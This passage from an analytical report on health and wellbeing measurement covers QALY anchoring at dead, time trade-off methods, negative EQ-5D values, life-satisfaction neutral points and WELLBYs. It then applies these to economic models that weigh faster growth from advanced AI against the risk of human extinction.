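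Putting dead at 0 determines how treatments that extend life compare with treatments that improve it, while putting full health at 1 only sets the unit. Suppose one drug gives a patient two more years at 0.5, and another raises a patient from 0.5 to 0.7 for five years. Each adds one QALY. If being dead were as good as a state at 0.25, we would have to rescale so that 0.25 became 0 and 1 stayed at 1. The first drug would then add 2 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.67 QALYs and the second 5 × 0.2 / 0.75 = 1.33, twice as many.

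### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

*The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement Among Patients with Chronic Wounds* describes the standard gamble, one method for finding a health state's value. A person chooses between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that restores normal health with probability p and otherwise kills them immediately. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. If this happens when p is 0.8, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, so the state's value is 0.8.

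This is the gamble from the start of the report, with one patient's survival at stake instead of everyone's. The patient's tolerated risk is (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0), or 20%. For a complete cure, the tolerated risk is always 1 minus the value of the present state.

The time trade-off replaces the risk with a shorter life. A state's value is x/10 when the person is indifferent between ten years in that state and x years in full health. Someone who thinks ten years in the state are as good as eight healthy ones therefore also gives it 0.8. The formula treats all years as equally valuable, which may not match how people think. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) try to correct for people who care less about later years or who especially dislike losing years they expected to have, in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*. People with that dislike give up too little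 time, which makes the state's value too high.

### Scores below zero

If someone would rather die than live in a state, they give up all ten years and the ordinary time trade-off stops at 0. Older studies then switched to a different question. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, the choice was between immediate death and a life of 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. At the point of indifference the good years exactly cancel the bad ones, so (10 − x) × v + x = 0, and the state's value is

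v = −x / (10 − x).

Someone who needs eight good years to make up for two bad ones gives the state a score of −8/2 = −4. The study measured time in steps of three months, so the lowest possible score was −9.75 / 0.25 = −39. One such answer, averaged with 39 perfect scores of 1, brings the mean to zero.

Researchers usually rescale these numbers before averaging them. The Canadian study replaced each negative v with v / (1 − v), which turns −4 into −0.8 and −39 into −0.975. It also used a linear rule as a check. Dividing by 39, for example, turns −4 into −0.10. The table applies both rules to the −4 and averages each result with a second person's score of 0.6 for the same state. The last row raises any score below −1 to −1.

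| Rule for negative scores | First person | Average of the two people |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −1.7 |
| v / (1 − v) | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Divide by 39 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Cut off at −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The two people give the same answers in every row, yet the state is worse than dead in three rows and better than dead in one. Rescaling also changes what a score means. The first person thinks a year in this state cancels four good years, but a score of −0.8 implies it cancels less than one. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method's variants, mentions using medians as an alternative, because one extreme answer can't move a median very far.

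*Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants* raises the further worry that two such different questions may not produce numbers on the same scale. The lead-time version keeps a single form of question by adding healthy years before the years of illness, so that people have more time to give up. But *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports that when researchers used this version for every state, people found it difficult and gave inconsistent answers. The composite version is a compromise that starts with the ordinary question and adds ten healthy years only when someone prefers death.

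In the composite version, the person compares t years in full health with ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state. If they are indifferent, t = 10 + 10v, so the bad state's value v is (t − 10) / 10. An answer of five years gives −0.5, and an answer of zero gives −1, the lowest possible score. The person who scored −4 in the older task would run out of years to trade and also score −1. A participant in *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods* refused the worst state no matter how many good years came before it. Taken literally, that answer implies a value of minus infinity, but it would also be scored as −1.

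Discounting makes states worse than dead look less bad. For someone who discounts later years at 5%, the first ten years count as 7.9 and the next ten as 4.8. If the true value of the state is −0.5, ten healthy years followed by ten in the state are worth 7.9 − 2.4 = 5.5. That is the same as 6.4 healthy years, so the state scores −0.36 instead of −0.5.

Some studies found that the average of the negative scores hardly falls as states become more severe, which would suggest that people aren't really answering the question. *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) offers a less worrying explanation. Suppose one person scores a severe state at −0.3 and everyone else scores it above zero. For a worse state, the first person's score falls to −0.5 and a second person's falls below zero, to −0.1. The average of the negative scores is still −0.3,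 although both people gave the worse state a lower score.

### How low the published values go

The most widely used health questionnaire of this kind is the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels for each, giving 243 possible states, and the newer one has five, giving 3,125. Researchers produce a country's value set by asking members of the public to value some of the states and using a statistical model to estimate the values of the rest.

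Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) produced a five-level value set for England from interviews with 996 people in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) report a new set for the whole UK, based on 1,200 interviews, in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues (2026) produced one for Nigeria in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*. *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health* compares the American sets.

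| Value set | Lowest value | States below zero |
|---|---|---|
| UK, three levels (1990s data) | −0.594 | 34.6% |
| England, five levels (2017) | −0.285 | 5.1% |
| UK, five levels (2026) | −0.567 | about 13% |
| US, three levels | −0.109 | 4.1% |
| US, five levels | −0.573 | 19.8% |
| Nigeria, five levels (2026) | −0.733 | 15.2% |

Two of the percentages were calculated for this report. The Nigerian figure comes from applying the published formula to all 3,125 states, of which 476 fall below zero. The figure for the new UK set is an estimate. Its states have an average value of 0.322 and a variance of 0.084, so zero is 1.1 standard deviations below the average. If the values are normally distributed, about 13% are negative. The same method gives 33% for the old UK set, close to the true figure.

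Other recent sets vary just as much. Yusuf and colleagues cite lowest values of −0.493 for Ghana, from 2025, and −1.116 for Uganda. *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, a 2026 paper on the children's version of the questionnaire, gives a lowest value of only −0.258.

Differences just as large occur within countries, so culture alone cannot explain them. In Germany, the lowest value is −0.205 in *Predicting EQ-5D-5L crosswalk from the PROMIS-29 profile*, which uses the older set, and −0.661 in *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life*. Modelling choices account for part of the variation. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, explain that the old UK formula subtracts an extra 0.269 whenever a state includes any extreme problem. Without this deduction, and with the rest of the formula unchanged,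 the worst state would score −0.325 instead of −0.594. But the questionnaire, the interview method and the public's preferences have also changed since the 1990s, so nobody can say exactly how much of the difference comes from each.

NICE never adopted the 2017 set for England, because an independent review raised concerns about its data and modelling. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that the review's findings are still contested. NICE has used the new UK set since 27 August 2026.

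The share of people in states below zero is smaller than the share of states below zero, because most of those states are rare. When Cheng and colleagues scored a 2017 health survey of adults in England, 1.2% were below zero on the new UK set and 0.7% on the 2017 set. The survey covered only private households, so it missed people in care homes, some of whom are probably in the worst states.

The values given to intermediate health states can matter more than the lowest value on the scale. The old and new UK sets have almost the same lowest value, but the average state scores 0.137 on the old set and 0.322 on the new one. The new set therefore places the average state further from death and closer to full health. Biz and colleagues recalculated the QALY gains in 39 NICE decisions using the new set, without changing the drugs' effects on health. Gains from cancer drugs, which mostly extend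 life, rose by 12.5% on average. Gains from non-cancer drugs that improved quality of life without extending it fell by 37.5%.

People's answers also depend on the first number of years the interviewer offers. *Influenced from the start* found that changing this number moved all the values up or down relative to dead, but barely changed the order of the states or the distances between them. *The Impact of Different DCE-Based Approaches When Anchoring Utility Scores* analysed the same choices in four ways and likewise found that the method changed the scale but not the ranking of states. Surveys of this kind are therefore better at ranking illnesses than at showing which ones are worse than being dead.

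### What patients say

Value sets mostly reflect the views of people who are imagining an illness. Devlin and colleagues give the usual reason for asking members of the public, which is that they pay for health care and may one day need it. People who live with an illness often value their lives more highly than others expect.

In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998), Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues asked 414 patients in four American hospitals time trade-off questions. On average, the patients considered a year in their current health as good as 9.7 months in excellent health, a value of 0.81. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up at most one month in twelve to be in excellent health. Another 6% would accept two weeks or less of excellent health in exchange for a year in their current health.

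The researchers also asked the patients' surrogates, the people who would make decisions for them if they couldn't. The surrogates expected the patients to give up more time than they really would, and a fifth of them underestimated the patient's score by at least 0.25, or three months in twelve. Comparing patients with surrogates is a better test than comparing them with a value set, because the surrogates were judging the same lives. The average error was only 0.05, so the study gives little support to the idea that healthy observers get everything wrong, though it does show that they can be badly wrong about a particular person.

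Tsevat told the Los Angeles Times, in *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, that adaptation may explain the reluctance to trade time for better health, since people get used to conditions they once thought unbearable. The hospital patients who survived a year were willing to trade even less time than before. Both findings leave out people who had died or were too ill to be interviewed, who might have answered differently.

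Old age alone doesn't make people unwilling to trade years of life for better health. In Ayalon and King-Kallimanis's *Trading years for perfect health* (2010), a national sample of older Americans considered ten years in imperfect health equal to 6.86 years in perfect health, a lower value than the hospital patients gave.

### Whether dead belongs on the scale

Some people won't trade years of life for anything, and their answers can move a state's average score across the zero point. Suppose five people put a state at −0.2 and a sixth gives up no time because their religion forbids choosing a shorter life, or because they have young children. The sixth person's score is 1, so the average is exactly 0. With one more such person, the state would count as better than dead, even though nobody had changed their mind about how bad it is.

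Refusals of this kind are hard to tell apart from confusion. Devlin and colleagues excluded 23 people who gave all ten states the same value, on the grounds that they had misunderstood the task or weren't engaging with it. A person who thinks it wrong to trade life for health would answer the same way. Another 150 people gave several states a 0 and none a lower score. In their model, Devlin and colleagues assumed that these people were unwilling to go below zero and that their true values might be lower. In *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, only 195 of 397 people judged any state to be worse than dead.

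An Irish study, *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, found that attitudes and beliefs significantly affect where people place dead on the scale. It warns against using one country's health-state values in another with different beliefs, and against relying on old values after a society has changed. Religious answers aren't necessarily mistakes, but when someone believes that ending a life early is wrong, their answer reflects what they think they are allowed to choose as well as how good the life would be.

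Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) argue in *Drop Dead* that health economists should stop using dead as an anchor. They consider it an arbitrary choice from the field's early days and think neither QALY gains nor cost-effectiveness analysis requires it. Their 2024 article, *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, adds that negative values cause fundamental measurement problems. A summary from OHE, the London research organisation that published the first paper, suggests "worst health state imaginable" as a replacement.

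They are right about treatments that leave the length of life unchanged, since those depend only on differences between states. It is harder to see how the proposal could work for treatments that extend life. Suppose the worst imaginable state is at −0.6 on the present scale and we make it the new 0. The two drugs were equal before, but now the one that adds two years at 0.5 gains 2 × 1.1 / 1.6 = 1.4 QALYs, while the one that adds 0.2 for five years gains 5 × 0.2 / 1.6 = 0.6. If we add up only the years people live, we treat death as being as bad as the worst state imaginable, and any extension of life counts as an improvement, however much pain the person is in. To avoid this, we would have to find a value for dead on the new scale, which means asking people the same difficult questions again. *Happy with Your Capabilities* acknowledges that nobody knows where being dead would fall on ICECAP,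 a measure of people's capabilities that sets zero at having none.

Negative values also face a moral objection. If a patient's state scores −0.3, saving their life for ten years counts as a loss of three QALYs, even if they very much want to live. Schneider's *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* includes an article that calls the QALY ableist because of what it implies about such states. An average taken from the public is a poor reason to overrule a patient who wants to go on living. But forbidding negative values altogether would also overrule people who would rather die than continue in extreme pain.

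### From one patient to everyone

In a time trade-off, someone already alive chooses between continuing in a given state and having a shorter life. The choice is therefore evidence about the neutral level for continuing a life, and fairly direct evidence if the person is currently in that state. Like a wage premium, it can't show whether to create a new life in that state, because that depends on the critical level.

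The answers are also hard to apply to a gamble with everyone's life. The adults in the 2017 survey had an average score of 0.891 on the new UK set. If a technology would either cure all illness or kill everyone, their average tolerated risk would be 1 − 0.891, or about 11%. On the old UK set, the same answers give an average of 0.833 and a tolerated risk of about 17%. But 45% of the adults reported no health problems. They would gain nothing from the cure, so they should refuse any risk of death for their own sake, and the average doesn't show this. Whether the sick may expose the healthy to a risk of death to be cured is a question about fairness that nobody in these studies answered.

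OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that value sets come from people considering their own health, and that people may answer differently when asked how a health system should treat others. In studies of end-of-life care, many people prefer improving patients' quality of life to extending their lives, although the new value set favours drugs that extend life. *Anchoring Latent Scale Values for the EQ-5D-Y at 0 = Dead*, by Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, found that the worst state on the questionnaire tended to score below zero when people considered it for an adult, but closer to zero for a child.

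Health is also only one part of welfare. A healthy person who is poor and lonely scores 1, so a technology that made them rich and gave them friends would add nothing on this scale and justify no risk. Some researchers use QALYs anyway to model when to build advanced AI, and they have to assume that life can become better than life in full health is today. Peasgood and colleagues avoided the restriction to health by using the time trade-off to value levels of life satisfaction.

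## Surveys of life satisfaction and of experience

Surveys of life satisfaction cover more than health. They ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and leave each person to decide what counts. To place death on this scale, researchers need the neutral point, the score that corresponds to the neutral level. Several teams have asked people where it is.

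### Counting in WELLBYs

Researchers at the London School of Economics developed the WELLBY, which is one point on this scale for one person for one year, according to a briefing on work by researcher Isaac Parkes. A programme that raises 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year gains 200 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point is. The Happier Lives Institute compares this with a programme that gives 100 people at 6 an extra year of life. The second programme gains 600 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0 and 100 if it is 5. The two programmes gain the same amount if the neutral point is 4.

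Dupret and Plant give a general formula for extending a life:

WELLBYs gained = sum over each extra year t of (W − N) × (1 − δ)^t, plus G × R

Here W is the person's life satisfaction in year t, N is the neutral point and δ is a discount rate for uncertainty about the future. G is the grief spared to each friend or relative, and R is the number of them. Without discounting or grief, the formula gives the same totals as the earlier example of 30 more years at 7: 60 WELLBYs if N is 5 and 150 if N is 2. Discounting at 3% a year lowers these totals to 39 and 97, but the second is still two and a half times the first. Including grief lowers that ratio a little. If a death would reduce the family's welfare by 10 WELLBYs, the undiscounted totals are 70 and 160. For someone at 4, 30 more years would be a loss of 30 WELLBYs if N is 5, so saving that person would be worthwhile only if it spared the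 family more than 30 WELLBYs of grief.

### What people say when asked

Dupret and Plant collect eight estimates from five teams. The research organisation IDinsight interviewed people in Ghana and Kenya in 2019. The Happier Lives Institute ran a pilot survey in the UK. Peasgood and colleagues did the time trade-off study mentioned earlier, Moss ran two small surveys for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Jamison and colleagues surveyed three countries. Five of the eight estimates are unpublished.

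| Neutral point | Team | What people had to judge | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | IDinsight | where on a ladder from 0 to 10 life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| 1.26 | Happier Lives Institute | when their life would cease being worth living | 79, UK |
| 2.00 | Peasgood and colleagues | how many years of life to give up for a better one | 75, UK |
| 2.39 | Jamison and colleagues | policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
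| 2.49 | Moss | the level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK |
| 2.54 | Jamison and colleagues | policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| 5.30 | Happier Lives Institute | where they would be if equally satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK |
| 6.05 | Moss | the minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK |

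Moss and Jamison used scales from 0 to 100. Dupret and Plant divide these scales by ten and warn that they mix several ideas of wellbeing. Moss's scale, for example, puts both extreme pain and extreme unhappiness at the bottom, and both extreme pleasure and extreme happiness at the top.

The eight estimates average 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. Neither average is a good compromise, because no estimate falls between 2.54 and 5.30, and Jamison's two results supply 88% of the weight in the second average. The teams seem to have measured at least two different things, since the six estimates based on death, non-existence or life not being worth living average 1.9, and the other two average 5.7.

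### Why questions about death get low answers

The Happier Lives Institute's pilot gives the clearest evidence of this, because the same people answered both kinds of question. All 128 participants said where they would put themselves if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied with their life overall. Their average answer was 5.30, and 69.5% chose exactly 5. Of these 128 participants, 79 also gave the level of life satisfaction at which their life would cease being worth living for them, disregarding any effects on others. Their average was 1.26. The samples are small, but sampling error on the lower figure is only about half a point either way, too little to explain the four-point gap.

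Most people answered below the average of 1.26. Of the 79, 38 answered 0 and 17 answered 1. Six seem to have given no number, judging by the published percentages, which would make the median 0. A minority of high answers pulled the average up. Some of those could be mistakes, since an earlier trial with 24 people produced many implausibly high neutral points and led the researchers to simplify the survey. The scale also stops at 0, even for someone who would want to live in a state far worse than their idea of 0, so mistakes at the bottom of the scale can only raise the average.

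The institute suggests several reasons for the gap. People may not think that wellbeing consists in life satisfaction. Someone who cares mainly about happiness, and expects happy moments even while very dissatisfied, can want to go on living at 2 without contradiction. People may also have imagined a bad patch rather than the rest of their life, or thought of their family despite the instruction not to. Or they may have felt it was wrong to call any but the most miserable life not worth living. Many people may also have chosen 5 for the balance question because it looked like the correct answer.

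Moss's result of 2.49 is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on happiness. The scale covered pleasure and suffering, so if people wanted to live only when they expected more good feeling than bad, their answers should have been near the middle. With only 35 respondents, this is weak evidence that people value being alive for reasons besides how it feels. Answers to Moss's other question were probably high because it used the word "acceptable", which makes people think about a decent standard of living.

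Fear of dying, which may inflate the value of a statistical life, could also lower answers about the neutral point, but Jamison's figures give this little support. People put the neutral point at 2.39 when a policy saved others from dying and at 2.54 when it saved them from non-existence. The question about non-existence is also the only one of the eight that comes close to the issue of which lives are worth adding.

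### The Treasury's choice of 1

The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* cites Peasgood's estimate that the neutral point of life satisfaction is about 2, but adopts 1. The Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) explains that about 0.01% of people take their own lives, while many more report a life satisfaction of 2 or below, which suggests that 2 is too high. The Treasury also wanted a number above 0, because some health states have negative QALYs and a neutral point of 0 would leave no lower scores to represent them.

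The argument from suicide is weak. People who get little from life may stay alive for their children, out of fear or religious belief, or because they expect things to improve. If the low suicide rate showed that people at 2 have lives worth living, it would show the same for almost everyone at 1 and at 0, and the Treasury would have no reason to stop at 1.

The Treasury mainly uses the neutral point to convert the value of a QALY into the value of a WELLBY. People without health problems average about 8, so with a neutral point of 1, a QALY covers 7 points. At £70,158 per QALY in 2019 prices, each WELLBY is worth £10,023. A second method, based on how much people would pay for a rise in life satisfaction, gives £15,649, and the recommended value of £13,000 is roughly halfway between. With a neutral point of 2, the first figure would be 70,158 / 6, or £11,693, and the midpoint would rise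 by less than 7%, so the choice hardly matters for this purpose. It matters much more to an analyst counting lives saved in WELLBYs, because an extra year at 3 adds twice as many WELLBYs with a neutral point of 1 as with 2.

The guidance is still in use. In June 2026, an MP asked whether the Treasury would update it, and the Chancellor pointed to the 2021 version and announced no revision (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). According to the briefing on Parkes's work, a WELLBY is now worth £15,920 in 2024 prices.

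The Treasury's figures can also be compared with the value of life implied by workers' wages. If life satisfaction rises by β points each time the logarithm of income rises by 1, a year of life is worth (W − N) / β years of income. For someone at 7, with a neutral point of 2, the Treasury's preferred β of 1.96 gives 5 / 1.96, or 2.6 years, which is close to Rosen's 2.8. But studies of lottery winners suggest a β of only 0.35 to 0.5 in the long run. A β of 0.35 gives 14 years, more than twice the 6 that Jones uses for the United States. Uncertainty about how much money raises life satisfaction therefore affects this ratio more than shifting the neutral point by 1 would.

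### How many people live below zero

The World Happiness Report publishes answers to a similar question, in which people place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. We estimate how many people fall below each candidate zero point using a simulation of the 2020 answers in 142 countries, home to 95% of the world's population. The simulation assumes that answers within each country follow a bell curve cut off at 0 and 10, and its worldwide average is 5.14. The shares in the table are interpolated between tenths of the population.

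The last column applies the tolerated-risk formula to a technology that would either raise the world average by two points, to 7.14, or kill everyone. With a neutral point of 2, for example, the tolerated risk is 2 / (7.14 − 2), or 39%.

| Neutral point | Share of people below it | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 4% | 30% |
| 1 | 7% | 33% |
| 1.26 | 9% | 34% |
| 2 | 15% | 39% |
| 2.54 | 20% | 43% |
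| 5 | 47% | 93% |
| 5.30 | 51% | extinction beats the status quo |
| 6.05 | 60% | extinction beats the status quo |

In the last two rows, the average person's welfare is below zero, so ending the world would count as an improvement even without the technology. Few people who said they would be equally satisfied and dissatisfied at 5 can have meant to endorse that conclusion. This is a good reason not to use the balance question to measure when death is no loss.

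The shares at the bottom of the scale are rough, since they depend on the assumed bell curves and real people answer in whole numbers. But even the Treasury's neutral point would put about 7% of humanity, more than 500 million people, in lives that are worse for them than being dead. The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively guesses that the share is about 10%. A low score today doesn't show that the rest of a person's life is not worth living, because someone at 1 this year may be at 5 in a few years.

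### Whether everyone means the same by a 5

These shares also assume that people everywhere use the scale the same way. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) tests this by comparing three large international surveys. Two of them asked the same life satisfaction question, yet the correlation between their rankings of countries was only 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. African countries scored 1.8 points higher on average in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup World Poll. If a country scores 4 in one survey and 5.8 in the other, and the neutral point is 5, an extra year of life there is a loss of 1 WELLBY according to the first survey and a gain of 0.8 according to the second. With a neutral point of 2, the year is a gain in both surveys, but nearly twice as large in the second.

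Translation problems alone can't explain this, because they should affect every survey that asks the same question. Even within a single survey, the Global Flourishing Study, Egypt came near the top of 22 countries on life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. The paper finds more consistency in which circumstances are associated with higher scores. That is reassuring for research on how to improve lives, but a neutral point is a level on the scale, and that level has to mean the same thing wherever someone applies it.

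In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, Plant (2020) offers a reason to expect people to interpret a survey scale in the same way. People who answer a survey want to be understood, so they try to guess how everyone else will read the scale. Strangers who have to meet in New York without communicating face a similar problem, and many choose Grand Central Station at noon. Plant thinks the obvious reading of a 0 to 10 scale is that its ends are the lowest and highest levels that occur in practice and its steps are equal. If people read it this way, both levels and differences are comparable between them. Plant doesn't claim that the scale has a true zero.

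The Happier Lives Institute's pilot gives this hypothesis mixed support. Asked what 0 meant, 48% of participants chose the least satisfied any human could possibly be, and 34% chose the least satisfied they personally could become. The ends of the scale largely determine what the other numbers mean, so this disagreement can move the neutral point. Suppose one person's scale covers every possible human life, and another's covers only the part from 2 to 10 on the first person's scale. If the first person puts a life at 3, the second puts it at (3 − 2) / (10 − 2) × 10 = 1.25. They could agree about which lives are worth living and still give answers almost two points apart.

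The evidence that people space their answers evenly is better. In the pilot, 56% said they did, and participants who chose 5 on the ordinary scale averaged 5,072 on a slider that ran to 10,000. Participants also said what heights would count as 0, 5 and 10, and their average answers were almost evenly spaced, at 138, 169 and 197 centimetres. Their average answers for income were very unevenly spaced, at about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) report experimental evidence that scale use is only mildly non-linear. They then re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 papers. Whether a factor raises or lowers people's answers was mostly robust to uneven spacing, but the size of one effect relative to another was not.

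A tolerated risk is this kind of ratio. Suppose each step below 5 represents a 20% larger change in welfare than each step above it. With a neutral point of 2, a gamble that could take people from 7 to 9 would have a tolerated risk of 2 / (4 + 3.6), or 26%, instead of the 29% that equal steps give. If the lower steps were twice as large as the upper ones, it would be 2 / (4 + 6), or 20%. Mild unevenness therefore changes the tolerated risk slightly less than moving the neutral point between 1.26 and 2, and much less than choosing between the low and high neutral points.

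### Asking about moments

A life satisfaction score is a judgement about a whole life, and people may judge badly how their days feel. Experience sampling avoids this by contacting people at random times and asking how they feel at that moment. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above* (2021) draws on 1.7 million such reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Both their feelings and their life satisfaction rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with no sign of a plateau above $75,000 a year. Log utility (γ = 1) predicts this pattern if people space their answers evenly. However, a straight line has no natural zero, so these data can show how fast welfare rises with income but not where it becomes positive.

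National Time Accounting, a system that measures welfare from how people spend their time and how they feel, comes closer to finding a zero. Its U-index is the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state, meaning one in which their strongest feeling is negative. People only have to compare their own feelings at a given time, so they don't all need to use the scale in the same way.

The U-index counts unpleasant time but ignores intensity. If a share s of someone's time is unpleasant, the bad outweighs the good only if the bad moments are on average more than (1 − s) / s times as intense as the good ones. This threshold is nine times when 10% of the time is unpleasant and four times when 20% is. Most lives with a low U-index are therefore probably positive, unless they include something like severe chronic pain.

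Three psychologists describe a more direct test in the blog post *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022). At random times of day, they asked 8,500 people what they were doing and whether they would skip to the end of it if this had no negative consequences. Someone making tea, for example, could skip straight to drinking it. On average, people would have skipped about 40% of their time. The question compares experience with no experience, so its zero point is the blank life that some philosophers use as their standard, and the fear of death has little effect on the answers.

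The blog's title overstates the result. People may skip a neutral or mildly pleasant journey because they are keen to arrive, and wanting to skip the washing-up doesn't show that life as a whole is bad. Even taken at face value, the answers imply that 60% of the time is worth having. By the same formula, life as a whole is bad only if the skipped stretches are more than one and a half times as bad as the others are good. That seems unlikely for most people if much of what they skip is merely dull, but the margin is smaller than many would expect.

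The tolerated risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how bad the skipped time is. A technology might either make all of that time neutral or kill everyone. If the skipped stretches are as bad as the others are good, life is now worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and would rise to 0.6, so the tolerated risk is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. If they are only a quarter as bad, life is now worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the tolerated risk falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. Asking people only whether they would skip a stretch can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would also have to ask how much good time people would give up to avoid the bad.

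### Who should choose the zero

Hedonists think that wellbeing consists in happiness, so for them more life is good for people who will be happy on balance and bad for people who will be unhappy, whatever those people think about it. Dupret and Plant point out that a hedonist should therefore put the neutral point on a happiness scale at 5, if 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. It doesn't follow that the neutral point for life satisfaction is also 5. People who are at 2 for satisfaction may expect to be at about 5 for happiness, which could be why they place the neutral point for satisfaction near 2. A survey that asked the same people for both scores could test this. If people at 2 turned out to be mostly unhappy, a hedonist would have to conclude that many of them are mistaken about whether their lives are worth continuing.

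Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in life satisfaction can say that each person decides what makes their own life go well, and so also decides when it stops being worth living. A person could then consistently be dissatisfied overall and still glad to be alive. This view gives a reason to trust people's survey answers about their neutral point, and for most people it implies a low one. It also undermines the Happier Lives Institute pilot's idea of using differences in people's neutral points to detect differences in how they use the scale. That method works only if everyone's neutral point is the same underlying level of satisfaction.

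Individual neutral points have awkward consequences for decisions about whom to save. If two people both score 6, but one has a neutral point of 0 and the other of 3, an extra year is worth twice as much for the first. People who have learned to expect little from life might therefore get priority over people with higher standards.

A gamble with everyone's life doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because adding up welfare across a population requires only the mean of the individual neutral points, not the median. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, the mean of 1.26 gives a tolerated risk of 34% for the world as it is now, while the median of 0 would give 2 / 7.14, or 28%. The difference comes entirely from the minority who gave higher answers, so it matters whether they understood the question. Dupret and Plant recommend that researchers show how their results change with the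 neutral point, and that new surveys use several methods in more countries.

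## Models that weigh growth against extinction by AI

Dupret and Plant's advice to show how results change with the neutral point would be useful to economists who model AI, because each published model uses only one zero. Jones, and Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in *The Economics of p(doom)*, examine what risk of extinction is worth accepting in exchange for much faster growth. Both models use CRRA utility and give death the value 0. Yet when γ is 2, the social planner in Jones's model, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises everyone's welfare, accepts a risk of up to 4.9%, while the planner in the other model accepts about 0.001%. The models' different growth and discount rates account for little of the gap. Nearly all of it seems to come from the level of consumption at which each model makes life no better than death.

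### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones begins with a very simple decision. An advanced AI makes consumption grow by g = 10% for every year it runs, and in each of those years it also has a probability δ = 1% of ending humanity. Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. With today's consumption as 1, the planner chooses T to maximise the probability of survival times the utility of the survivors:

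e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply every option equally, so they drop out. Running the AI slightly longer adds a probability δ of losing u(c), and it raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The planner stops when the loss equals the gain, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans today if we infer it from the value of a statistical life. The right-hand side is 10. The AI should therefore run until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

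With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c is 4, meaning consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the probability of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes 4.5 years, and the risk is 4%. With γ at 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the risk is 2%.

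The planner would choose these risks but would tolerate higher ones. If the only options were no AI and AI that could raise consumption 55-fold, the log-utility planner would compare a utility of 6 without AI to 10 if AI succeeded, and would tolerate an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

Jones describes the values of δ as made up, and also considers a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%. The ratio g/δ then falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the value of γ. This result depends on the figure of 6. With the higher consumption figure that Jones used in 2025, a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption, and the log-utility planner would run the AI for five years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

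The role of the zero point is easiest to see when γ is 2. If z is neutral consumption as a share of today's consumption, utility is 1/z − 1/c, the value of a year of life is c/z − 1, and the planner stops the AI when consumption reaches 11 times the neutral level. In Jones's calibration z is 1/7, so the planner stops the AI when consumption reaches 11/7 of today's level, which is the 57% rise given above. If z were 1/2, the planner would run the AI for 17 years, until consumption had risen 5.5-fold, with a 16% risk of extinction. If neutral consumption were below 1/11 of today's level, or about $3,600 a year, today's consumption would already be past the stopping point and the planner would never start the AI.

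### One decision and one risk

Jones's richer model replaces the choice of T with a choice between adopting the AI and never adopting it. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. Society faces the whole risk when it adopts the AI, and none afterwards. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year and discounts it. The effective discount rate, r, is the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate at 1% and the death rate at 1%, so r is 2%.

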